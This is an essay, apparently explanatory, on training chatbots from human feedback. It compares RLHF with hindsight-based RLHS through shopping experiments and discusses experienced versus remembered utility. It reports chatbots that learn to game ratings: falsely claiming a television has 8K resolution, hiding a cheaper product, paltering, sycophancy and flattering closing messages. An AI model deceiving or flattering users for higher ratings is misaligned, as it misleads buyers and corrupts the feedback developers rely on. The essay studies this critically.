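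This can help even if the world model is inaccurate. A developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so nothing the assistant says can affect the prediction. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the simulated outcome, even if the simulation contains errors. They are right about manipulation, but an assistant could still benefit from a fixed error. If the world model wrongly treats every television from one brand as having the feature, training will favour an assistant that recommends that brand.

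### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead the rater needs to see. When a rater compares outcomes A and B after watching N steps of each, the probability of preferring A lies within the range

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

ΔR is the difference in total reward over an unlimited future, β is how reliably the rater picks the better option, and σ converts the result into a probability. The term after ± is the largest effect the unseen future could have. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from −1 to 1, this term is 18 when N is 0, 2.2 when N is 20, and 0.09 when N is 50. A rater who sees far enough ahead therefore judges almost as well as one who sees the whole future.

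The proof assumes that rewards have an upper and lower limit, and that the rater compares sums of rewards, as in Christiano and colleagues' formula. The theorem concerns only how far ahead the rater sees, although the paper's abstract claims that the result holds for simulated outcomes. The case for simulation rests on the separate argument about manipulation. The theorem also doesn't cover a rater who is too optimistic about the future, because it treats ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0, in which the rater ignores the future.

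The assumption about sums matters most here. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that the person "can accurately estimate all rewards received so far", which someone who follows the peak-end rule can't do.

### A simulated shop

The main experiments took place in a simulated shop. A buyer chose among three products and had one requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot knew most of the products' features, but the buyer had to ask about them.

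The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the buyer, deciding what to buy and then choosing which of two shops had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant, kept 1,000 of them for validation, and tested on another 1,200 examples.

They scored each purchase as in the television example. For buyers who also cared about price, a suitable product's score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 when another suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

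The experiments used two training algorithms: PPO, which uses a reward model as in the usual RLHF recipe, and DPO, which adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. The simulated buyer received limited information about the outcome under partial hindsight and complete information under full hindsight. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted from five stars to a scale from −1 to 1.

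| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO, immediate rating | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO, full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Training with PPO on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction, but at least 71% of buyers must have bought an unsuitable product, since no purchase can score below −1. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with DPO on immediate ratings told a buyer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the product information didn't specify its resolution. The version trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television, the cheapest one that definitely qualified.

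Customers who never bought anything would have scored 0. Ordinary RLHF therefore produced a chatbot worse than no chatbot, and RLHS produced one only somewhat better. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because in some scenarios no product met the requirement.

True utility after PPO training was also positive with a fairly weak world model. It was 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, instead of the model ten times its size.

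Liang and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, reporting that RLHS also improved on RLHF for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. They then gave the trained models standard tests on unrelated subjects. On one set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. Sycophancy, measured by how far answers shifted with a user's stated preferences, changed less, from 0.70 after RLHF to 0.67 after RLHS. These gains are modest, but notable because the models had been trained to sell televisions more honestly, not to do well on these tests.

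*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports the diagnosis. Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. In tests that included the shopping data, RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth. One form of bullshit the paper examines is paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are literally true. A simple fact-check wouldn't catch this, but a buyer might after seeing what they bought.

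### Two hundred shoppers and the option to return

Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots, which were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, on 200 American adults. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service.

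After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

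The first ratings, given at the end of the interaction, were nearly the same for a chatbot that most people regretted trusting and one that served them fairly well, so they would have given a company little basis for choosing between the two. After the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a full point.

The study provides less evidence than its 200 participants suggest. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so everyone who asked the same question in a scenario got the same answer, and the results depend heavily on ten scenarios. The reported P values come from ordinary t-tests, which treat the participants as independent. Nobody spent their own money or waited for a delivery, and the median participant finished in under five minutes. "Regret" therefore means returning an imaginary product that failed to meet someone else's requirement. This is a sensible test of whether the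 advice was accurate, but it reveals little about the regret someone might feel after messaging a former partner.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios from the training data. The simulated buyer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's in 95% of cases. Comparing it with the majority hides how much individuals disagreed, but the agreement suggests Llama-3.1-70B was a reasonable substitute for human shoppers in this simple task.

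### Missing facts and distorted memory

The shoppers' first ratings were misleading because they lacked a fact. Ratings can also mislead when the rater knows everything, because memory gives some moments too much weight. Let M stand for the way a person's memory turns a series of moments into a verdict. Then, roughly,

$$\text{rating at the close} = M(\text{conversation}) + \text{guess about the outcome}$$

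$$\text{rating in hindsight} = M(\text{conversation, outcome})$$

With hindsight, the rater no longer has to guess the outcome, but still uses M. The outcome also becomes the last moment in the series, so if M gives extra weight to endings, it will give extra weight to the outcome.

An early workshop version of *RLHS* attributes the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback", but a delay can affect either error. A delay helps with missing facts only if the person learns something in the meantime. In the garage-sale studies, people's preferences changed overnight even though they learned nothing new.

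An experiment could separate the two errors by asking people to rate a long conversation after it ends. Half would learn the outcome before rating, and half of each group would also look back first at ratings they had given during the conversation. Learning the outcome would change the final ratings if missing facts were the problem, and looking back would change them if memory were. The shopping study tested only the effect of learning the outcome, and its conversations had at most two rounds of questions, so memory had little to distort. During training, a language model did the rating with the whole conversation in its prompt.

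Hindsight doesn't supply all the missing facts. In one example, a buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, and the buyer chose it. The racks were adjustable, so the buyer would have had no reason to complain unless they learned about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. To catch this, the rater has to know how a different choice would have turned out.

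### A bad hour followed by a lucky refund

Suppose someone spends an hour asking a company's chatbot for a small refund. The chatbot keeps losing track of the order and asking the same questions. On a scale from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral, each of the six ten-minute stretches feels like a −4. The next day the money arrives anyway, because the company has decided to refund every customer. Receiving it feels like an 8 for ten minutes.

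A second customer has a helpful chatbot, and the whole hour feels like a 4. The company then refuses the refund for reasons the chatbot couldn't influence, which feels like a −8 for ten minutes.

| | Bad hour, then a refund | Good hour, then a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced utility (sum of seven stretches) | −16 | 16 |
| Verdict on the hour, before the result | −4 | 4 |
| Verdict after the result, if w = 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
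| Verdict after the result, under the peak-end rule | 8 | −8 |

Before the two customers learn the result, their ratings are in the right order. When w, the extra weight on the ending, is 0.2, learning the result almost eliminates the difference between the ratings. Under the exact peak-end rule, learning the result reverses the order, and the useless chatbot gets an 8. The first customer's verdict turns positive once w is above about 0.22, which is slightly higher than the value that weekly mood surveys suggested for everyday experience.

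The high score might be a fair judgement of how things turned out for the customer. If the refund pays the rent, it deserves far more weight than ten minutes of pleasure. But the chatbot did nothing to earn the high score.

People may make some allowance for luck. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people don't judge decisions solely by how they turn out, and proposes a training method that compares each decision with the best available alternative. A rater who thought this way would give the first chatbot little credit for the refund. However, the question "How satisfied are you?" encourages people to rate the result.

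Luck averages out over many conversations. Suppose half of all customers get the refund, whichever chatbot they use. With w at 0.2, the helpful chatbot averages 2.7 and the useless one −2.7. Training would still favour the helpful one, although the gap has shrunk from 8 to 5.5. Under the exact peak-end rule, both chatbots average zero, because the result is always both the most intense moment and the last, and the hour before it has no effect on the rating.

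Rating in hindsight therefore solves part of the original problem. A charming goodbye no longer comes at the end of what the user is rating, so the chatbot gains little from it and more from working to give accurate advice. But a tedious middle can lower the rating no more than before, or even less. U doesn't correct this because it includes only what happens after the conversation ends. A chatbot that takes an hour to recommend the right television has the same U as one that takes a minute, unless the delay has later consequences. Whether the lost hour should count depends on which kind of utility the feedback should measure.

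According to the project page for *RLHS*, a model can raise its reward by manipulating a rater's beliefs or emotions. Showing the rater the outcome corrects a false belief about a television, but it may do less to change the rater's fondness for the chatbot that sold it, which could still raise the rating.

More training won't remove a bias that every rater shares. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's errors during training follow a pattern that a question-answering AI system can learn, a sufficiently capable system will generalise in undesirable ways. The theorem concerns the correctness of answers rather than user satisfaction, so it applies here only by analogy. But a rater who always overweights the ending also makes errors in a learnable pattern, and seeing the outcome before rating doesn't change that pattern.

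### Using what people do later

Developers can also learn about consequences by tracking what users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses an immediate signal, the "Love" reactions that users give to a chatbot's messages. A reward model trained on these reactions predicted how often users would give them to new versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten past updates. The reactions also correlated with whether people kept using the product long term. But the paper warns that a model judged by this signal alone would put too much weight on a positive tone, and it recommends separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

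*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces the single reaction with predictions of several kinds of behaviour at several later times. This makes some kinds of gaming easier to spot. If a new version earned more praise today but fewer return visits next month, a developer could see the conflict and change how much each behaviour counts towards the reward.

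Unlike RLHS, these methods use evidence from real users, but they still depend on memory. People decide whether to come back partly based on what they remember, as the students did when they chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial. A chatbot with dull conversations and memorable endings could therefore do well on return visits too.

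## Should feedback aim at experience as lived or as remembered?

A chatbot with dull conversations and memorable endings is doing well only if feedback should measure how people remember a conversation rather than how it felt at the time. Experiments can show how much the two measures differ, but choosing between them also requires a view about what is good for people. For years Kahneman defended measuring experience as lived, but he later came to doubt it. Some philosophers think that adding up moments is itself a mistake.

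### Three axioms and a theorem

The most exact case for experience as lived is in the 1997 paper by Kahneman and colleagues. They ask which rules a ranking of utility profiles should follow, and they propose three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode, one that feels neither good nor bad, leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total for the whole episode.

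The first two axioms imply temporal monotonicity. Suppose an unpleasant episode ends with an extra neutral minute. By the first axiom, the total stays the same. Now make that minute unpleasant. By the second axiom, the total can't rise, so extra discomfort, however mild, never improves an episode.

Neither the peak-end rule nor a plain average obeys the first axiom, as the series 2-5-8 shows when five neutral minutes follow it:

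| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Plain average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-0 | 15 | 3.75 | 4 |

The peak-end rule implies that an ordeal becomes half as bad if the person sits quietly for five minutes afterwards and counts those minutes as part of it.

The third axiom is the most demanding. It implies that the contribution of one stretch of experience doesn't depend on what came before or after it. Given some technical conditions, such as continuity, Kahneman and colleagues prove that all three axioms hold exactly when the ranking follows an integral:

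$$\text{total utility} = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

Here u(t) is instant utility, and v is a nondecreasing function that assigns 0 to a neutral moment. The theorem shows that a ranking of episodes satisfies the axioms if and only if it orders them by an integral of this kind.

The function v converts reported feelings into amounts that can sensibly be added. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives the example of someone who judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, so that v(−5) is twice v(−3). The function can be steep enough to give great weight to the worst moments. If v were the cube of the rating, one minute at −8 would be as bad as eight minutes at −4. But no choice of v makes the longer cold-water trial better than the shorter one, because the extra thirty seconds were still unpleasant.

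The man with amnesia and two toasters, one of which shocks him, shows why a measure of experience as lived would be useful. If asked the next day, he would rate his breakfasts equally, and only a record made at the time would reveal the shock. Kahneman and colleagues think ordinary people are more like this man than economists assume, since the students in the cold-water experiment also chose avoidable pain.

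They don't conclude that somebody else should choose for people. Their example removes one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them, but leaves others, including the value of freedom and the risk that those with the power to overrule people will abuse it. Feedback could be abused in this way if a company dismissed poor ratings by claiming that its users don't know how much they enjoyed themselves.

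The theory is also limited to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility the relevant standard. Its axioms specify how to add up feelings once that judgment has been made.

Read suggests that this judgement would require two conditions. First, the measure must capture everything relevant about how the person feels. Colonoscopy patients' pain ratings may not do this, because the patients may also have felt fear, hope or even curiosity. Second, the episode must be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that it could fit into any life without changing the other parts. Read couldn't think of an episode that meets the second condition. A colonoscopy doesn't meet it. He had a painful one as a doctoral student, and recalling it still makes him double up in fear.

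This is a serious problem for scoring an episode with a single number, but it matters less for comparisons. If two chatbots give a user the same correct answer, one in a minute and the other after an hour of repeated questions, the later effects of the answer are the same and mostly cancel out, so how the time felt is a reasonable basis for choosing between them. This reasoning doesn't hold when advice leads two users to act differently, because the later effects then differ too.

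### The case for memory

One reason to aim at remembered experience is that memory guides later choices. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people can learn from experience to seek only what they remember as good. This explains why businesses care about memories, but it doesn't show that memories are a good standard, since the man with amnesia also chooses by what he remembers.

The better argument for aiming at remembered experience is that memories last. Kahneman said in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018) that memory is "the only thing we get to keep". In a 2005 paper that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden compare memory to a photograph album rather than a home movie. They note that the life with the greatest total of happy moments may not fill the best album. Mitrouchev adds that people buy souvenirs and take pictures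 so they can keep enjoying a holiday for the rest of their lives.

Read distinguishes the remembered verdict, which is only a measurement, from the act of remembering, which is a further experience, as in the case of the ruined symphony. If memories matter because people enjoy them for years, then the enjoyment matters, and the integral of experience over time already includes that enjoyment as long as the integral extends past the end of the episode. Mitrouchev, who is sympathetic to remembered utility, accepts that its contribution can be counted this way, but notes that experienced utility then becomes very hard to measure in practice.

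The disagreement is therefore partly about quantities. Among the cold-water participants who felt clear relief, discomfort averaged about 6.5 during the extra thirty seconds. If the milder memory made each second of thinking about the trial one point less unpleasant, a participant would have to think about it for a little over three minutes to offset the extra pain. Few people are likely to spend that long remembering a tub of cold water. They may spend many hours remembering a wedding or the birth of a child, so a good ending to one of those could make up for a great deal of discomfort. Most chatbot conversations are more like the cold-water trial, because people are unlikely to spend long remembering them.

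Mitrouchev also defends the remembered verdict directly. A patient may wrongly believe that the longer procedure hurt less, but the belief is true to him, and his well-being is what is supposed to matter. Mitrouchev compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people any pleasant experience they want. He suggests that someone who thinks a pleasant illusion in the machine is as good as the real thing has little reason to dismiss a pleasant illusion about the past.

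However, the two illusions differ. A person in the machine does feel the pleasure, but a patient who chooses the longer procedure because he thinks it hurts less will feel more pain, although he wanted less. The cold-water participants were in the patient's position, since on average they remembered the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall. Mitrouchev's argument would fit someone who knew which trial hurt more and still wanted the nicer memory.

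### How Kahneman changed his mind

When Redelmeier and Kahneman published their first colonoscopy study in 1996, they left it to doctors to decide whether patients' experiences or memories mattered more. In 1999 Kahneman sided with experience and proposed a measure called "objective happiness", which Alexandrova (2005) explains and criticises in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*. People carry a handheld computer that beeps during the day, and at each beep they report how good or bad that moment is. The total over time is their objective happiness.

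It is objective only in the sense that nobody has to look back and judge. The ratings are still the person's own, and their income and health don't enter the calculation. Kahneman wrote at the time that people "do not generally know how happy they are", and by 2004 he and several colleagues had proposed basing a national index of well-being on measures of this kind.

The photograph album in Kahneman's 2005 paper with Sugden was already an objection to this programme. In a 2010 talk he still used the ruined symphony to defend the experiencing self. But in October 2018 he told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that people want to be satisfied with their lives and with the story they tell about them, rather than happy in his sense.

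According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*, Kahneman thought satisfaction rests mostly on comparisons. His research found that time with friends makes people feel good, yet people with long-term goals often don't make time for it. In November 2018 he told Conversations with Tyler that this was one of his reasons for leaving the field. Asked whether he had maximised happiness or satisfaction in his own life, he answered, "Neither." He also said he almost never went back to old photographs and had little empathy for people who relive their holidays.

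Accounts differ on whether Kahneman moved from favoring experience to favoring memory. According to a tribute published by the Economics Observatory, he eventually came to think life satisfaction was the best measure. But in a public interview in July 2022, he said that he had given up on happiness as the whole solution, that he had not adopted life satisfaction in its place, and that the problem had left him baffled.

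He had doubts because his theory of well-being didn't match what people want for themselves. The economist Paul Dolan objected in the same discussion that people make many mistakes about what will make them happy, so their goals aren't necessarily the right standard. Dolan had also asked a few hundred students to choose between being happy from day to day and being satisfied with their lives, and about 40% chose day-to-day happiness.

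Kahneman's later view, that people want a satisfying life story, gives little support to end-of-interaction ratings. A satisfying life story comes from things like raising a family or doing good work. A compliment at the end of a helpline call might add half a star to the rating, but it wouldn't improve the caller's life story.

### Does the order of events matter?

Several critics reject the third axiom, which makes the order of moments irrelevant. Mitrouchev imagines John, who plays football and then has a beer. He rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and running on a full stomach −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that moments can be added freely only when they are far enough apart not to affect each other.

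But the integral correctly ranks football before beer well above beer before football, because the order changes how each one feels. The axiom concerns the order of the feelings, after the numbers have been adjusted for those effects. In a similar example from Kahneman, someone wins $500 and then $10,000, and afterwards loses his memory. The small prize is more enjoyable if it comes first, so the order of the prizes matters. But if we know only that he had one great pleasure and one smaller one before he lost his memory, it is much harder to see why their order should matter.

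A stronger objection would keep the feelings the same and change only their order. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman describes one life that begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins with a blissful childhood and declines into misery. Each moment in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. Velleman expects most people to think that the rising life is better, so the value of a life can't simply be the sum of its moments.

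This preference might be the same mistake voters make when they overrate a president whose term ended well. People who compare two lives described in a paragraph could be giving extra weight to the last thing they read. Velleman considers a related suspicion that readers secretly imagine the joys and miseries of later life as more intense. He replies that, if asked, they would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. Such an answer is weak evidence, since the cold-water participants could also have said that the trial they chose was less unpleasant.

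Velleman's example of two marriages is harder to explain away. In one life, ten bad years of marriage end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, ten equally bad years lead to happiness with the same partner. Daily well-being is identical in both lives, including its trend and ending. Velleman still prefers the second life, because there the bad years became the foundation of something good, while in the first they were wasted. A reader may struggle to imagine the divorce without also imagining extra pain, but an end effect can't produce this preference.

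Velleman explains this by arguing that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A politician who wins an election after years of struggle has earned a reward, whereas one who wins the lottery and retires has only had a windfall, even if both feel equally good. Velleman thinks that coming later does not by itself make success more valuable. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, would have no preference.

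This argument against adding up moments doesn't support the peak-end rule either, because a warm goodbye doesn't make the hour of repeated questions before it useful groundwork.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, defend the opposite view, that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. On their definition, atomism treats well-being at a moment as more basic than well-being over a lifetime, and ignores the order of episodes when adding them up. An atomist can allow that a good moment involves more than pleasure, for instance that reaching a goal benefits a person beyond how it feels. Moments could then still be added up, but beeper surveys that record only how people feel would no longer measure the right thing.

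Mitrouchev also questions whether every moment should count equally. A man might care more about his evenings at home with his cat than about getting up for work, and so give the evenings more weight. Mitrouchev weighs this against an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined someone who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. This person would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer more pain.

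Mitrouchev wonders whether people always need a reason for such preferences, but the man in his example has one. He values playing with his cat more than going to work, so if he worked nights, he would give the extra weight to the daytime hours he spent with the cat. Giving a moment extra weight only because it came last seems much more arbitrary, like caring more about a moment because it fell on a Tuesday.

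### Judging the past with new information

Alexandrova objects to objective happiness because a rating given on the spot can include only what the person knows and thinks at that moment, and some of what matters may become clear later. One of her examples is someone who feels elated at a rival's failure and is later ashamed of having felt that way. Another, which she takes from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, is a woman who is happy with her partner until she discovers that he has been using her. A third is a mountaineer who looks back on a gruelling expedition and decides that life gets no better.

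Kahneman could reply that the shame and the hurt are feelings too, so they lower the total when they occur. Alexandrova finds this inadequate because the first person, besides feeling bad now, thinks she wasn't really happy then. To this person, being happy includes living up to her values.

Alexandrova accepts that nobody can change how a past moment felt, but her argument is about a person's overall judgement of their well-being, which includes approval as well as pleasure. She is persuasive here, since people who are supposed to be the best judges of their own lives should be able to revise an early judgement. But that doesn't make every late judgement an improvement. The deceived woman has learned a fact, whereas the cold-water participants had learned nothing after the trials and had lost information about how the trials felt. Alexandrova concludes that objective happiness may be the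 right measure in some settings but not others, and that deciding which takes ethics as well as psychology.

### Four test cases

#### The extended colonoscopy

Someone who cares only about remembered utility should welcome the extra interval, since it lowered remembered discomfort by half a point. Someone who cares about experience has to weigh the pain it added against the discomfort it prevented later. The extended procedures lasted about 0.8 minutes longer, and pain near the end averaged 1.7, so the interval added the equivalent of roughly 1.4 points of pain for one minute. If recalling the procedure became half a point less unpleasant, just under three minutes of recollection would offset the added pain.

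A patient who was as frightened by the memory as Read was could easily reach three minutes. The two standards may then agree, even before counting any benefit to health. But the half-point difference is in what patients said about the procedure, and nobody measured how it felt to remember it. Velleman's argument doesn't support the extra interval, because the interval doesn't become a lesson or a reward. None of these calculations makes up for failing to tell the patient about it.

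#### A flattering last message

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan, and the chatbot's final message calls the plan brilliant. If that message feels 3 points better than a plain goodbye, it raises the average over a twenty-turn conversation by 0.15. In the earlier model of the verdict, which puts an extra weight of 0.2 on the ending, it raises the closing score by 0.72, almost five times as much.

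If the plan fails, the total over the following year includes the lost savings, while a score given at the end of the interaction does not. If the praise is instead for a poem that the user never shows to anyone else, it never has bad consequences. Experienced utility and remembered utility both count that praise as a small benefit, even if it was false. Alexandrova's deceived woman can revise her judgement only because she finds out. Anyone who objects to undetected flattery needs a separate standard of honesty, which the flattered user's ratings cannot supply.

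#### A hard lesson

A chatbot tutor refuses to give a student the answers, so she spends an hour working them out. Each ten minutes feels like a −2, for a total of −12. If the tutor had given her the answers, each ten minutes would have felt like a 3, for a total of 18, which is 30 points more. She would probably rate the easier tutor higher at the end.

Measuring experience for longer may correct this, because the student's later successes would then count. But suppose they add only 20 points, and she still says the hour was worth it. A strict believer in experienced utility has to tell her she is mistaken, but Velleman would not. He points out that if the value of a life were simply the sum of the value of its moments, someone invited to learn from a personal tragedy could reasonably answer, "No, I think I'll read a book instead." People want the lesson to come from the misfortune so that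 the misfortune wasn't a total loss.

In a discussion summarised by Pomona College, students distinguished pain that is part of an activity from pain that is incidental to it. Overcoming pain is part of running a marathon, whereas the pain of childbirth is incidental, because the parent wants the child and would gladly skip the pain. A student's effort is like the marathon runner's. An hour spent reminding a chatbot of an order number is incidental, and it is still wasted even if the user later describes it as character-building.

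#### A forgotten episode

If a person forgets an episode completely, there is no remembered utility to measure. If only memory counts, a shock from a toaster does no harm to a man who forgets it. Most people would find this hard to accept. A drug that erased the memory would not excuse a surgeon who hurt patients unnecessarily. Complete forgetting is the clearest case for counting experience, and the argument also applies to ordinary tedium, since someone who has forgotten last month's useless helpline call still spent an hour on it.

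Velleman can agree, because he is judging how well a life goes rather than how fondly the person remembers it. He claims that the life that improves over time is the better one, whether or not it makes a better story.

### Showing people the record

One possible way to tell a mistake from a genuine value is to show people the moment-by-moment record and see whether they keep their verdict. Kahneman and colleagues did something close to this in unpublished experiments. Almost everyone who compared hypothetical profiles of a short and a long trial side by side chose the short one.

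This suggests that the preference for the longer trial is an error. If people valued a gentle ending enough to accept more pain for it, they should still want it when they see both profiles. Voters behaved similarly. When Healy and Lenz told them the total growth over a president's term, they stopped giving extra weight to the last year.

The mountaineer would probably pass the same test. If she saw a graph of the cold, exhaustion and fear she felt, she could agree that every point was accurate and still call the expedition one of the best times of her life, because her verdict never depended on misremembering the discomfort.

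The evidence so far has an important gap because the profiles were hypothetical. People judging a graph had no memory of the trials to weigh against it, and someone who had been through both trials might trust their memory over the graph. A direct test would show cold-water participants their own discomfort records before they chose which trial to repeat.

The comparison was also unusually easy, because the longer trial contained the whole of the shorter one and then added more pain. Real choices usually involve trade-offs. Consider two painful episodes made of the same moments in opposite orders, 8-5-2 and 2-5-8. By the axioms, they are equally bad. If people looked at both and still preferred 8-5-2, which gets easier, the check would not settle whether their preference was a mistake. A supporter of the axioms could call it a stubborn illusion, like equal lines that look unequal even to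 someone who has measured them, while a follower of Velleman could call it reasonable.

A graph of feelings may also bias people towards one answer. It makes duration conspicuous and leaves out whatever the scale didn't measure, such as the pride of finishing or the discovery that someone was lying. The deceived woman's record would show a happy relationship, so she needs to know about the deception more than she needs the graph. The man with amnesia has no verdict to revise, so the record would give him his first reason to avoid the toaster. That is a strong argument for keeping records, but it is a different use from helping people revise their verdicts.

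Finally, the check treats the person's informed judgement as final. Someone who believes that only feelings matter has no reason to accept this, because an informed person can still choose more pain. Parfit thought that such a choice could be reasonable if the person had a purpose, such as becoming tougher or strengthening their will. The check can reveal that purpose, but it can't settle whether the purpose justifies the pain.

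### What to ask for in hindsight

Each view leads to a different design for feedback. If experience as lived is the standard, a developer should sample users' feelings at random moments during the conversation and for some time after it, weight each feeling by how long it lasts, and add them up. RLHS does only part of this, because its measure of user utility leaves out the conversation itself.

RLHS also discounts the future. Kahneman and colleagues reject this for experienced utility because it favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms. But removing the discount would weaken the RLHS theorem, which relies on distant steps having almost no weight. Pension advice, for example, might have its largest effects decades after anyone gives a rating, and without a discount those effects would count in full. A developer can still reasonably give later events less weight when they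 are less likely to happen, since this reflects their probability and not a preference for the present.

If remembered utility is the standard, one question after the event is enough, but the developer has to choose when to ask it. In the garage-sale studies, preferences changed overnight, and the idea of remembered utility gives no reason to treat either day's answer as more correct. Counting every time the person remembers the episode would avoid the choice, but that is a way of measuring experience.

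The arguments of Velleman and Alexandrova suggest asking the user later, once they know how things turned out and have seen how the conversation felt along the way. The developer could then ask, "Was the difficulty worth it?" This would give the demanding tutor proper credit, which neither a closing score nor a simple total reliably does. It would also take more of the user's time than the other methods, so it is better suited to a small sample of conversations than to every conversation.

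For most everyday uses of a chatbot, the case for experience as lived is stronger. The irritation of a slow or confused conversation is incidental to the task, people rarely spend long remembering it, and a nicer memory of it does them little good. Remembered verdicts are still useful for predicting who will come back. Where the effort is part of the point, as in teaching or therapy, the user's informed verdict deserves more weight than the total of their moment-to-moment experience.

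A chatbot could learn to game that verdict as well. It could easily imitate Velleman's redeemed misfortune by ending with a message that tells the user how much they have learned from a frustrating hour. A user who believes this may say the difficulty was worth it even though the chatbot failed. The record and the facts about the outcome should therefore come from a source other than the chatbot, and the question should be about something the user can check, such as whether they can now solve a similar problem alone.
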